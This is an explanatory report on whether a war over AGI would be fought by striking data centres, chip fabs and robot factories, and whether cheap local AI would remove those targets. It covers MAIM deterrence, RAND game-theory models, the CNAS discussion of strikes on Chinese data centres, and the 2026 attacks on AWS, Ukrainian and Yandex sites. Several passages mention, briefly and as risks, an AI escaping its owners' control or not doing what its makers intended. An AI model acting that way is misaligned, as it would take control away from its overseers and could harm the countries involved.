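# Would a war over AGI be fought over data centres and robot factories, and would cheap local AI remove the target?

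## What does it mean to fight a war over AGI by attacking buildings?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Some strategists expect that a state which saw a rival getting close to AGI would try to stop the rival by attacking its data centres, the factories that make its chips, and perhaps later the robot factories that would let AI act on the physical world. Others answer that capable AI may soon run on small server farms or home computers, in which case bombing large buildings would not stop the rival. Judging between these views requires knowing how developers make AI and what it takes to run it.

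Definitions of AGI differ. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses roughly the definition above in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it more strictly, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A system could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one, so two governments watching the same rival could disagree about whether it had built AGI. CNAS also says that AGI might arrive with no distinct, observable moment, in which case a government that meant to strike beforehand would not know how long it had. Some of the writing on deterrence concerns a later stage, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

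### How developers make AI, and where it sits

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units connected to one another. The model's weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection. Training is the computation that produces the weights. The developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct its mistakes. Inference is running the trained model, for instance when someone asks it to write a program. Compute is the computing power available for training and inference. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as graphics processing units (GPUs).

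Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes a great deal of compute. According to Bengio and colleagues, the most compute-intensive stage, pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The chips all work on the same set of weights and must keep exchanging their corrections, so developers prefer to put them close together with very fast links. Inference now takes more compute too. Reasoning systems work through many intermediate steps before they answer, so part of what a model can do depends on how much compute its owner uses to run it. Running more copies of the model also takes more hardware.

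The resulting sites are enormous. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), puts the biggest, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware in November 2026. With cooling, the whole campus could need more than 1,200 megawatts at peak, based on the multiplier of 1.2 that Epoch assumes for companies such as Amazon. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. A large nuclear power plant produces 1,000 megawatts (Quartz, 2026). Epoch reckons that about four in five of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. They measure how much power a site can draw, which may be more than it does draw.

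Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU. The leading sites of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2, the Tennessee site of Elon Musk's AI company, has an estimated 1.4 million in 2026. China has no comparable site on record. The site Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

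A data centre can be several buildings. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data centre if it has a single owner or operator and specialised AI hardware, and the buildings are usually within 10 kilometres of each other. Data centres are also easy to spot. Epoch works out their size from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and a government can do the same.

The model itself is much harder to destroy by bombing, because its weights are a file that can be stored on many disks at once. A strike that levelled a campus would destroy the machines there, but it would destroy the model only if nobody held a copy elsewhere. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so copies spread as soon as the developer releases it, and Bengio and colleagues note that no one can recall them afterwards.

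### The argument for expecting such a war

A war over AGI fought by attacking buildings would open with preventive kinetic strikes. A kinetic strike uses physical force, unlike a cyberattack. A preventive strike is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, when the rival is not about to attack.

Contributors to online forums about AI risk were already arguing about attacks on buildings in a war over AGI when chatbots were still new. Some held that a country whose robots could build more robots would soon outproduce everyone else, cover its territory with factories and survive even a nuclear attack, so its rivals would have to strike early or accept defeat. Others replied that modern industry depends on fragile supply networks, and that destroying things costs much less than building them. Policy papers took up the subject in 2025, many in response to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction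 (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance. By June 2026, after Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf, military journals were discussing it too. In *Data Center Warfare*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the new megacampuses to become high-value strategic targets.

Put as an argument, the expectation needs four premises.

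1. AI gives a state decisive power only when the state runs it at scale.
2. Scale needs large, fixed sites.
3. An attacker can destroy those sites faster than their owner can replace them.
4. The stakes are high enough to move a state to attack.

Premise 1 rests on the idea that AI able to do people's work behaves like a labour force. One copy of an expert-level system is worth one more expert, or a few, while ten million copies are a workforce that no rival can recruit. CNAS lists faster growth in productive capacity and new military capabilities among the ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China, but warns that neither is automatic, because the state has to apply its AGI to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and turning AGI into power may sometimes not work. The premise also depends on the word "only". If a few hundred copies could design one decisive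 weapon, a state would have reason to fear its rival's AI at any scale, and destroying most of the rival's machines would not be enough.

In 2026, developers clearly train and serve their best models from very large sites, which supports premise 2 for now. But the argument requires this to still be true of the AI over which states would go to war, and we can't infer that from the size of current campuses.

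Premise 3 compares how fast data centres can be built with how fast they can be destroyed. Quartz reported in 2026 that the fastest builder was aiming to take a new campus to gigawatt scale in twelve months, whereas a missile strike takes minutes or hours. But the outcome also depends on how much compute the owner has elsewhere and how quickly its total was growing. If a state's total compute doubles every seven months and an attack destroys half of it overnight, the attack sets the state back seven months, provided it can keep building at its old pace. The delay is much longer if the attacker keeps striking or destroys the chip fabs (the factories that make semiconductors) needed to replace the losses.

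Governments' willingness to take risks, the subject of premise 4, is the hardest of these to measure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two reasons for scepticism: destroying data centres would dramatically escalate current tensions between the United States and China, and most past sabotage has happened in wartime. But CNAS, a think tank, recommends that Washington run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The recommendation is weak evidence of what any government intends, but it shows that serious analysts consider the question open.

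### The counterpoint

The best-known reply challenges only the premise that scale needs large, fixed sites. One version is about running AI and the other is about training it.

The version about running AI starts from local inference, which means running a model on hardware the user holds, from a home computer to a small server farm. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, points out that millions of laptops and other devices contain AI accelerators that sit idle for most of the day, and that local models have become good enough to use them. The group is concerned with economic competition, and wants the United States to measure itself by the total intelligence it can deploy, including on household machines, rather than by data-centre capacity. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes related work by Stanford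 and the company Together AI on whether local inference can draw demand away from centralised infrastructure. Neither text is about war, but if computing capacity were spread over millions of devices, no single site would be worth a missile.

Cheap local AI would remove the target only if small machines were capable enough individually and could together replace the large data centres. Tests on a home computer can show how capable a model it can run, but not whether all of a country's home computers and small server farms could do the work of its large campuses. That requires adding up their computing capacity.

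*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a bolder claim about training, that big data centres will at some point no longer be needed to push AI beyond the current frontier, once enough gains in algorithms, hardware and distributed training have accumulated. The claim doesn't include a date. Bengio and colleagues more modestly report that distributed computing and distillation have made many AI projects less dependent on large, centralised infrastructure. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This works even when the teacher's developer keeps the weights private, and some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system. Because it needs a stronger teacher, distillation can spread an existing ability quickly but cannot by itself move the frontier. A world full of excellent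 small models might therefore still depend on a few large sites for the next improvement.

### What an attacker might want to destroy

The phrase "bombing the data centres" can refer to three different aims. One is to stop the rival from training better models. If the attack succeeded, the rival would stay at roughly its present level and would still have every existing model whose weights survived somewhere. The attacker would have to act before the decisive training run finished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that if progress needs large pre-training runs, those could be relatively easy to sabotage, and it treats physical attack as one of several possible means.

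Another aim is to shut down the running fleet of AI workers, meaning all the copies of a model that are doing coding, weapons design, intelligence analysis or other work for the state. The fleet is worth attacking for as long as the war lasts. The loss would be immediate but might be temporary, because any surviving machine with enough memory can load the same weights and carry on, although far fewer copies would be running.

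An attacker might also target the factories that build robots. In an interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that superintelligent AI would eventually be limited by its inability to affect the physical world directly, and would pour resources into robotics. He imagines car factories converted to make robots, much as governments converted civilian industry to make arms in past wars. In one scenario he describes, today's best robots weld and build under the control of superintelligences in a data centre. An attacker could then halt the factory by destroying the data centre, wherever the factory stood, but would have to hit the factory itself if the robots carried their own AI.

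An attacker could not always choose between destroying the AI in use and stopping the training of new models. Epoch AI notes that one facility can handle many workloads in parallel, so the campus training next year's model may also be running this year's. The aims still need separating because cheap local AI affects each of them differently. Good local inference would make the AI in use hard to destroy, but it would not directly protect training, which would need distributed training methods. A state that ran all its AI on laptops would also still need somewhere to make robots.

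### Two readings of "feasible"

Whether cheap local AI makes a war over AGI less feasible depends on what "feasible" means. If it means that the attack could achieve its purpose, then local AI makes war less feasible. When a rival's AI runs well enough on machines in offices, universities and homes, an attacker could destroy every large data centre, suffer the retaliation, and still face a rival that had its AI, so a government that understood this would have no reason to attack.

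But "feasible" can also mean that a state could bear the losses from entering the war, and in that sense local AI may make war more feasible. While both sides depend on large, exposed data centres, a state that strikes must expect to lose its own. A state whose AI would keep running on scattered small machines after its data centres were destroyed has less to fear from retaliation.

Both can be true at once, because the two sides may be in different positions. If one state has moved its important AI onto small machines and its rival has not, the rival gains little by bombing the first state's campuses, while the first state can do the rival serious harm and might think its own losses bearable. If both have moved, neither has much to aim at in the other's AI, though each might then be readier to fight over something else, such as territory. How much a state keeps in any of these cases depends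 on what its small machines can do, since they may be able to run its existing models but not train the next one.

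## Why might a state attack a rival's AI infrastructure?

A state might attack because it expects a rival's AI to leave it permanently weaker and thinks waiting will make this harder to prevent. The best-known account of how states would act on such fears is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Its proponents see it as a way to avoid war, since no great power should attempt dominance if it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt.

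### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They modelled the name MAIM on mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could still destroy the other after a first strike.

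Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a great power would see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival. A rival that kept control of the AI could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control could endanger every country, including those that had no part in building it. They therefore expect a great power to act before the project is finished. They also think AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, so a state that tries to pull decisively ahead should expect its project to fail. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

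The sabotage could range from mild to violent. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what the rival was building. It could then covertly make the rival's training go badly, without the rival knowing why. If that failed, it could mount an open cyberattack. Kinetic strikes on data centres come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues call them "likely unnecessary". In the worst case, a state could threaten things that have nothing to do with AI, or widen the conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore predict sabotage much more confidently than bombing. Still, the possibility of violence makes the milder steps more threatening. A government that could repair the damage from a cyberattack in a month would not fear one much if it knew that nothing worse could follow.

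Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to build AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Fewer deaths would make the attack less likely to lead to a wider war. But a government would also find it easier to order an attack that kills few people, so remote siting might make an attack more likely.

States have faced a similar choice over rivals' nuclear programmes. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's programme but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq kept seeking a bomb in secret. These cases show that governments take preventive attack seriously. They are weaker evidence that a government would attack a country able to hit back hard, since Iraq could do much less to Israel than China and its allies could have done to American forces in Asia.

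### When would an attack pay?

A simple inequality shows what a government would have to believe before it attacked. Call the expected loss from the rival's lead L, the chance that a strike prevents that loss q, and the expected cost of the resulting war W. The attack pays when

q × L > W

Suppose a government weighs lives, territory and independence on a single scale, and puts the harm from a rival's lead (L) at 100 and the harm from war (W) at 60. A strike is worthwhile only if it has a better than 60% chance of working. If the government thinks the rival's lead would be ten times as bad, a chance above 6% is enough. Two analysts could agree on every military question and still disagree about whether to attack, because one expects AGI to bring modest advantages and the other expects it to decide who runs the world.

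L is the chance that the rival gets a decisive lead multiplied by the damage that lead would do. If the chance is 10% and the damage is 1,000, L is 100. Intelligence about the rival's progress helps a state estimate L.

A strike also has to be better than the alternatives. Suppose covert sabotage has a 20% chance of working and costs 5, while a missile strike has a 50% chance and costs 60. The strike is better than doing nothing once L passes 120, but sabotage is the best option whenever L is between 25 and about 183. This fits the order of steps in MAIM, where covert sabotage comes before missile strikes.

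A strike on a rival's AI infrastructure may only delay its progress towards AGI. The value of the strike then depends on how long the delay lasts and what the attacker does with the time.

### How bad would a rival's lead be?

Hendrycks and colleagues set L very high, close to national survival. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, gives reasons for a lower figure. It sets out five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, new military capabilities, influence over the world's information, loss of control over the AI, and the political effects of AGI at home. The last two could hurt the country that gets AGI first. An AI that escaped its owner's control might do its worst damage there, and a government whose voters were losing their jobs to AI might have little energy left to dominate other countries.

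It is also unclear how likely China is to gain such a lead soon, partly because it may not be trying very hard. Stokes considers four ways to describe China's approach to AGI and concludes that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. If that is right, a strike meant to stop a Chinese dash for AGI could hit a country that was mostly trying to put useful AI into its factories.

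*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of the chance of war. It is a working paper from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. They define AGI much as CNAS does, and they assume fast technical progress so that they can study the politics. They set out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply them to three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to an attack.

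They judge war unlikely, but find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. MAIM mainly addresses the reverse case, in which a state that is falling behind attacks the leader.

The inequality suggests why a monopolist might be more willing to attack. A state that already has AGI knows what it is worth, whereas a state watching a rival approach AGI has to guess. The monopolist may also have new weapons or better cyber capabilities, which would make a strike more likely to work and lower the expected cost of the war. A state that is behind would have to attack an opponent that may already be stronger. The monopolist would still have to decide whether a rival's AGI was dangerous enough to justify a war, and W could be enormous against a nuclear-armed rival, however good the monopolist's AI was.

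Burdette and Demelash's estimate is a judgement drawn from scenarios, and nobody can check it against real cases because no state has yet had AGI. It is still useful for correcting the assumption that a high-stakes race must end in war. Even badly frightened states have a strong reason to avoid war, because it harms both sides and the attacker can't be sure of achieving its aims.

### Sabotage as a game

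Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, applies their methods to the United States and China. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once. The two economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, and yet the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. (In an equilibrium neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone.)

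The small example below uses invented payoffs to show how this happens. Each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better for the United States in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs, so both sabotage and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

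This result holds only if sabotage leaves each state better off whatever the other does. That may be true of covert cyberattacks. It is much less plausible for missile strikes between nuclear powers, because both would suffer very large losses if both attacked, and a government might well put up with an attack rather than retaliate in kind.

The standard solution to a prisoner's dilemma is repetition. If the countries play repeatedly, each can threaten to answer any sabotage with permanent sabotage. The weight a country gives the next round relative to this one is d, which includes the chance that there will be a next round. Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − d), while sabotaging now and suffering mutual sabotage afterwards is worth 4 + d/(1 − d). With the payoffs in the table, cooperation holds whenever d is at least one third.

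Root finds instead that repeated play makes competition and instability worse, as do allowing pre-emptive strikes and adding "wonder weapons", meaning destabilising weapons that might follow from an AGI breakthrough. The textbook formula helps to show why repetition would not easily stabilise an AGI race. If a wonder weapon raised the reward for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 4 to 10, cooperation would require d to be at least 7/9, or about 78%. But if a breakthrough could settle the contest for good, there might be no later round in which to punish sabotage, so d would be low when cooperation needed it to be high.

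The last version of Root's model adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation or AI that does not do what its makers intended. These risks could make cooperation on nonproliferation worthwhile.

If the countries slowed down, they would have much less reason to attack. Another RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), examines why they might not. It models the race as a game without sabotage. Each of two countries chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety, and its choice affects its chance of developing AGI first. Exactly one country will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff A, and the other receives a payoff B. The study defines AGI more strictly than Burdette and Demelash do, as AI that can substitute for human cognition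 on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks.

One paper's main result is that countries tend to accelerate AI development when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

A simplified version with made-up numbers illustrates the second half of that result. Let A be 100 and B be 20. Suppose accelerating alone gives a 70% chance of being first, equal effort gives 50%, and both countries lose C if the winner accelerated.

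- If C is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both end up with 50, although both would have had 60 at the baseline pace.
- If C is 40, there are two stable outcomes. When both keep to the baseline pace each gets 60, and a country that broke away would get only 48. When both accelerate each gets 20, and a country that slowed down alone would get 16.

In the second case, neither country wants to race, but each will if it expects the other to. An agreement that both could check would be enough to keep them from racing. In the first case, an agreement would also have to punish cheating. The threat of sabotage is one possible punishment, and may be the only one available to a state that has no treaty and doesn't trust its rival.

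### The CNAS report and strikes on China

Stokes openly discusses attacks on Chinese data centres. He starts from the view that the United States is some months ahead, but that China could make a "surprise technological breakthrough" and reach AGI first, or come close to it. He wants Washington to examine its possible responses, from diplomacy and spying to cyberattacks and military force, including preventive strikes on data centres before China has AGI.

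Stokes ranks the measures by danger. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him saying that a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. He thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". In TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026), he calls kinetic attacks the final option, the most dangerous and with the most risk of escalation. This is nearly the same order as in MAIM, although Stokes is writing about what Washington should prepare for, while Hendrycks and colleagues are describing a balance between rivals.

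CNAS formally recommends a scenario exercise, a narrower proposal than in the headlines, in which American agencies would have to work out what they could attack and weigh the risk that strikes would lead to a general war. At an online event in September 2026, Stokes said that the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China and better tracking of the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models.

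CNAS stipulates that AGI is imminent or already exists, and works out what would follow. It makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive, though Wilkins and TechRadar both present Stokes as assuming that it is inevitable. The case for a strike depends on AGI actually being close, which CNAS assumes for its scenario but a real government would need evidence for.

Stokes also suggests that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Theft would directly reduce L in the inequality. A copy of the rival's weights would end its monopoly without destroying anything, and the thief would need only enough compute to run them. Stokes thinks China's alleged record of taking American intellectual property would justify this legally and morally. But he warns that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to gather technological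 secrets.

Critics have mostly focused on the danger of war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, warned that strikes would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. He called it reckless to attack data centres over how China might use them in future. That objection applies to any preventive attack, since by definition the victim has not yet done what the attacker fears.

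TechRadar points out that if the United States may bomb Chinese data centres because it does not trust China with AGI, China could claim the same right against American ones. China has more reason to worry now, since the United States is ahead. An American policy of preventive strikes would also give Beijing reason to expect an attack whenever its models improved, and so to hide its progress or strike first.

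The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times answered with an opinion piece, *Military strikes on China's data centers?* (2026). It compares using force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism, and says that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be called a strategic threat. It also points out that CNAS has long advised the US government and that one of its founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. The newspaper fears that such ideas could reach official policy by the same route.

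The piece offers poor evidence for that intention, though. It quotes Stokes on working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" and treats the remark as an admission that he wanted influence from the start, but Stokes was describing how officials once learned about nuclear weapons, by understanding the science and then thinking through what it meant for policy. Still, the piece shows how an American exercise might look from Beijing. Officials in Washington may think of a scenario exercise as a way to discover that strikes are a bad idea, but an opponent who hears about it can reasonably conclude that Washington is planning them.

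### Red lines, observability and credibility

MAIM is named after a doctrine of nuclear deterrence, and most objections to it are about how the two differ. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires it to act first, before its rival has done anything violent, based on what it believes the rival is about to build. A state about to bomb a data centre also has much more to lose than one retaliating after a nuclear attack.

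It is hard for a state to draw a red line, meaning a point beyond which its rival should expect an attack, because a "bid for dominance" can build up gradually, whereas a nuclear explosion is a distinct event. Hendrycks and colleagues single out one kind of project as especially dangerous, an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research by itself and each generation builds a better one. Even this has no clear starting point, because developers can hand the research over to AI gradually. A state that drew the line early would have to attack over ordinary commercial research, but if it chose a later point, it might find that the rival had already crossed it.

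Setting a red line does not help if nobody can tell when the rival crosses it. Satellites can show a data centre's size, but not which algorithms it runs or how good the resulting model is. TechRadar asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI.

Imperfect intelligence can lead a state to attack the wrong target more often than one might expect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is months away from a decisive breakthrough, and that warning signs appear 80% of the time when this is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Seeing the signs raises the chance to only about 31%, so a government that attacked on that evidence would be wrong more than two times in three. In the inequality, L would be less than a third of what the government would lose if the danger were certain.

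Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to demand inspections. A leading state that wants to avoid attacks on its data centres has a reason to show that they are running consumer services. Inspections could work for known sites, but they work less well for algorithms, and a government that feared espionage might not want inspectors near its best models.

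Defenders of MAIM can also reply that deterrence has never needed perfect information or precise red lines. The leading state only has to think an attack is likely enough to make its project a bad bet. If it is about to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, even a modest chance of losing the project could make an agreement look attractive. This seems right as far as it goes, but the same vagueness that makes the leading state cautious also makes its rival more likely to attack over a false alarm.

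The remaining problem is credibility, and analysts disagree about basic military facts. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat at the centre of MAIM is not credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Wilkins's article says that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." Both claims can be true, because a missile can wreck a building, but MAIM requires an attacker to stop an entire national programme, with spare capacity and copies of its model weights, in a large country with air defences. If only nuclear weapons could do that, the attacker would be threatening to start a nuclear war over a computing project, and a leader might reasonably bet that its rival would not do it.

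MAIM's proponents could fall back on covert sabotage, which has a far lower W. The threat would be more believable because it would be less frightening to carry out. But sabotage also has a lower q, since the victim can restore its systems and watch more closely the next time. A threat only to delay the leading state may not deter it if it thinks it is racing for control of the future.

### Reducing the reasons to attack

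Some analysts would rather make a rival's lead less dangerous than threaten to destroy it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to live through the arrival of AGI, whoever gets there first, by making its AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities. They present this as an alternative to trying to win the race or limit its pace.

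The strategy reduces the incentive to attack by changing two terms of the inequality. If the United States could cope with a rival's AGI, it would have less to lose from the rival's lead and so less reason to strike. If its own AI could survive an attack, the rival's chance of success would be lower, so the rival would also have less reason to strike. The strategy requires neither a red line nor exact knowledge of the rival's progress, which are MAIM's biggest difficulties. But it assumes that resilience is possible. Someone who believes that superintelligence would overwhelm any defence within months will see no point in preparing to withstand it.

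Faster AGI development might also reduce the danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that Perry World House commissioned with RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability. Her title, "Racing Toward Clarity", suggests a concern with uncertainty, which also produces false alarms. By contrast, Abraham and colleagues treat acceleration as adding risk, because countries speed up by moving resources away from safety.

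Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Even if it produced no treaty, the channel could let one side explain a suspicious new building before the other decided what it was for. It would help less with a breakthrough in algorithms, which a government might prefer to keep secret.

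## What have the attacks on data centres in 2026 shown?

Until 2026, there were almost no real cases to inform arguments about bombing data centres. In March, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and in the autumn Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres. These attacks show a good deal about how easily a large site can be put out of action and how its owner recovers. They show much less about a war over AGI because, as far as the reports show, none of the attackers was trying to stop a rival from building it.

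### Iran's attacks in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran replied with hundreds of drones and missiles, which hit American bases as well as airports, hotels and oil and gas installations in neighbouring countries. Before dawn on 1 March, drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Soon afterwards a drone damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, it was unclear whether that drone had narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else nearby. According to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), the attacks are believed to be the first direct military attack on one of the giant American cloud companies.

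Amazon first blamed the outage on connectivity and power problems, then confirmed that drones had hit its buildings. According to the company's account in The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, the strikes damaged the structures and disrupted their power supply. Debris started fires, and firefighters shut off mains power and the generators while they put the fires out. The fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. About 60 AWS services in the region stopped working properly, and people in the UAE lost access to banking and food delivery apps.

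Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", which are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networks. A customer who spreads work across zones should be able to carry on if one fails. But the drones struck two of the UAE's three zones. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual redundancy failed because several sites were damaged at once.

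Losing a second zone is much worse than losing the first. Suppose a region has three zones, each running at two thirds of its capacity. If one fails, the other two can take over its work by running at full capacity. If two fail, the third can do only half of the region's work, however well customers have planned.

The attacks did lasting damage. MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report from mid-September, found one AWS site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain still mostly offline after more than six months. Amazon had given no date for finishing the repairs. In a notice that Mehr News' *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش* dates to 15 September, Amazon told customers that it had been "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the damaged facilities. Most customers had already restarted in other regions, using backups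 or data they could still copy. *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that some customers' data is permanently lost and that Amazon has not charged for services in the affected areas since the attacks.

Iran's attacks continued into April. On 31 March its Revolutionary Guards warned that they would treat 18 American companies in the Gulf as "legitimate targets", according to Simanjuntak, a fellow at the Asia Society. An analysis published by Georgia Tech cites a Financial Times report that a drone struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April, and a claim by Iranian state media that Iran had attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai. The Oracle attack is less certain because the claim came from one of the combatants.

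Mehr News, an Iranian news agency, relays a TIME article that lists Iran, too, among the places where computing infrastructure was attacked in 2026. This is too little to establish who attacked, what the sites did or how badly they were damaged, so the Iranian cases are weak evidence.

### Russia's attacks on Ukraine

Russia had hit Ukrainian digital infrastructure before, but it stepped up the attacks in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, links the increase to setbacks on the battlefield. In its assessment, quoted in NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026), the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms", including weakening Ukraine's economy.

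The Russian defence ministry gave a military reason for each attack. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site CNews, collects the ministry's claims.

| When | Site | What the ministry said the site did |
|---|---|---|
| September | De Novo, Kyiv | Processed intelligence for the army |
| September | New-Telco | Exchanged internet traffic for Ukraine's defence ministry |
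| September | United DC | Carried the security services' international communications |
| Late September | Vodafone and Omega Telecom, Kyiv | Gave the army high-speed internet |
| Early October | Ukrsibbank, Kyiv | Collected, processed and stored intelligence |
| 2 December | A data centre in Dnipro | Gave the army communications and internet for handling intelligence and satellite images |

The ministry had an obvious interest in making every target look military. Its claims might be true of some sites, but they are better evidence of what Russia wanted people to believe than of what the buildings were for. CNews could not say how badly the drones had damaged the Dnipro site or whether it was repairable.

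The effects on civilians are better documented. The late September attacks cut off internet access for 100,000 households and interrupted television broadcasts, according to Morales's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (2026). An attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district on 25 September killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Many older data centres stand in cities, where attacks on them can endanger residents.

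The Ukrainian web hosting company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data centre on 23 September. Only about one client in 20 was affected, according to Stokel-Walker in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо*, because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia in case of an attack.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russia

Ukraine retaliated in October, when its drones struck three Yandex data centres over four days. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, along with taxi, payment, food delivery and cloud computing services. The sizes below come from Tatar-inform's *«Яндекс» не может восстановить почти 3% данных клиентов Cloud после атак*, and the details of the supercomputers come from TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*.

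| Site | Date | Power | Effect | Supercomputers there (peak petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo | 8 October | About 12 MW | Stopped completely | Chervonenkis (29.4), Lyapunov (20.0) |
| Kaluga | 9 October | 63 MW | Stopped in part | None listed |
| Vladimir | 11 October | About 40 MW | Stopped completely | Galushkin (20.6) |

Yandex's payments, taxis, food delivery, music and smart-home services had problems. So did many businesses that rented its computers, including the online retailer Wildberries and the supermarket chains Pyaterochka and Magnit. People in Armenia, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Serbia complained that they couldn't order taxis, according to LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026).
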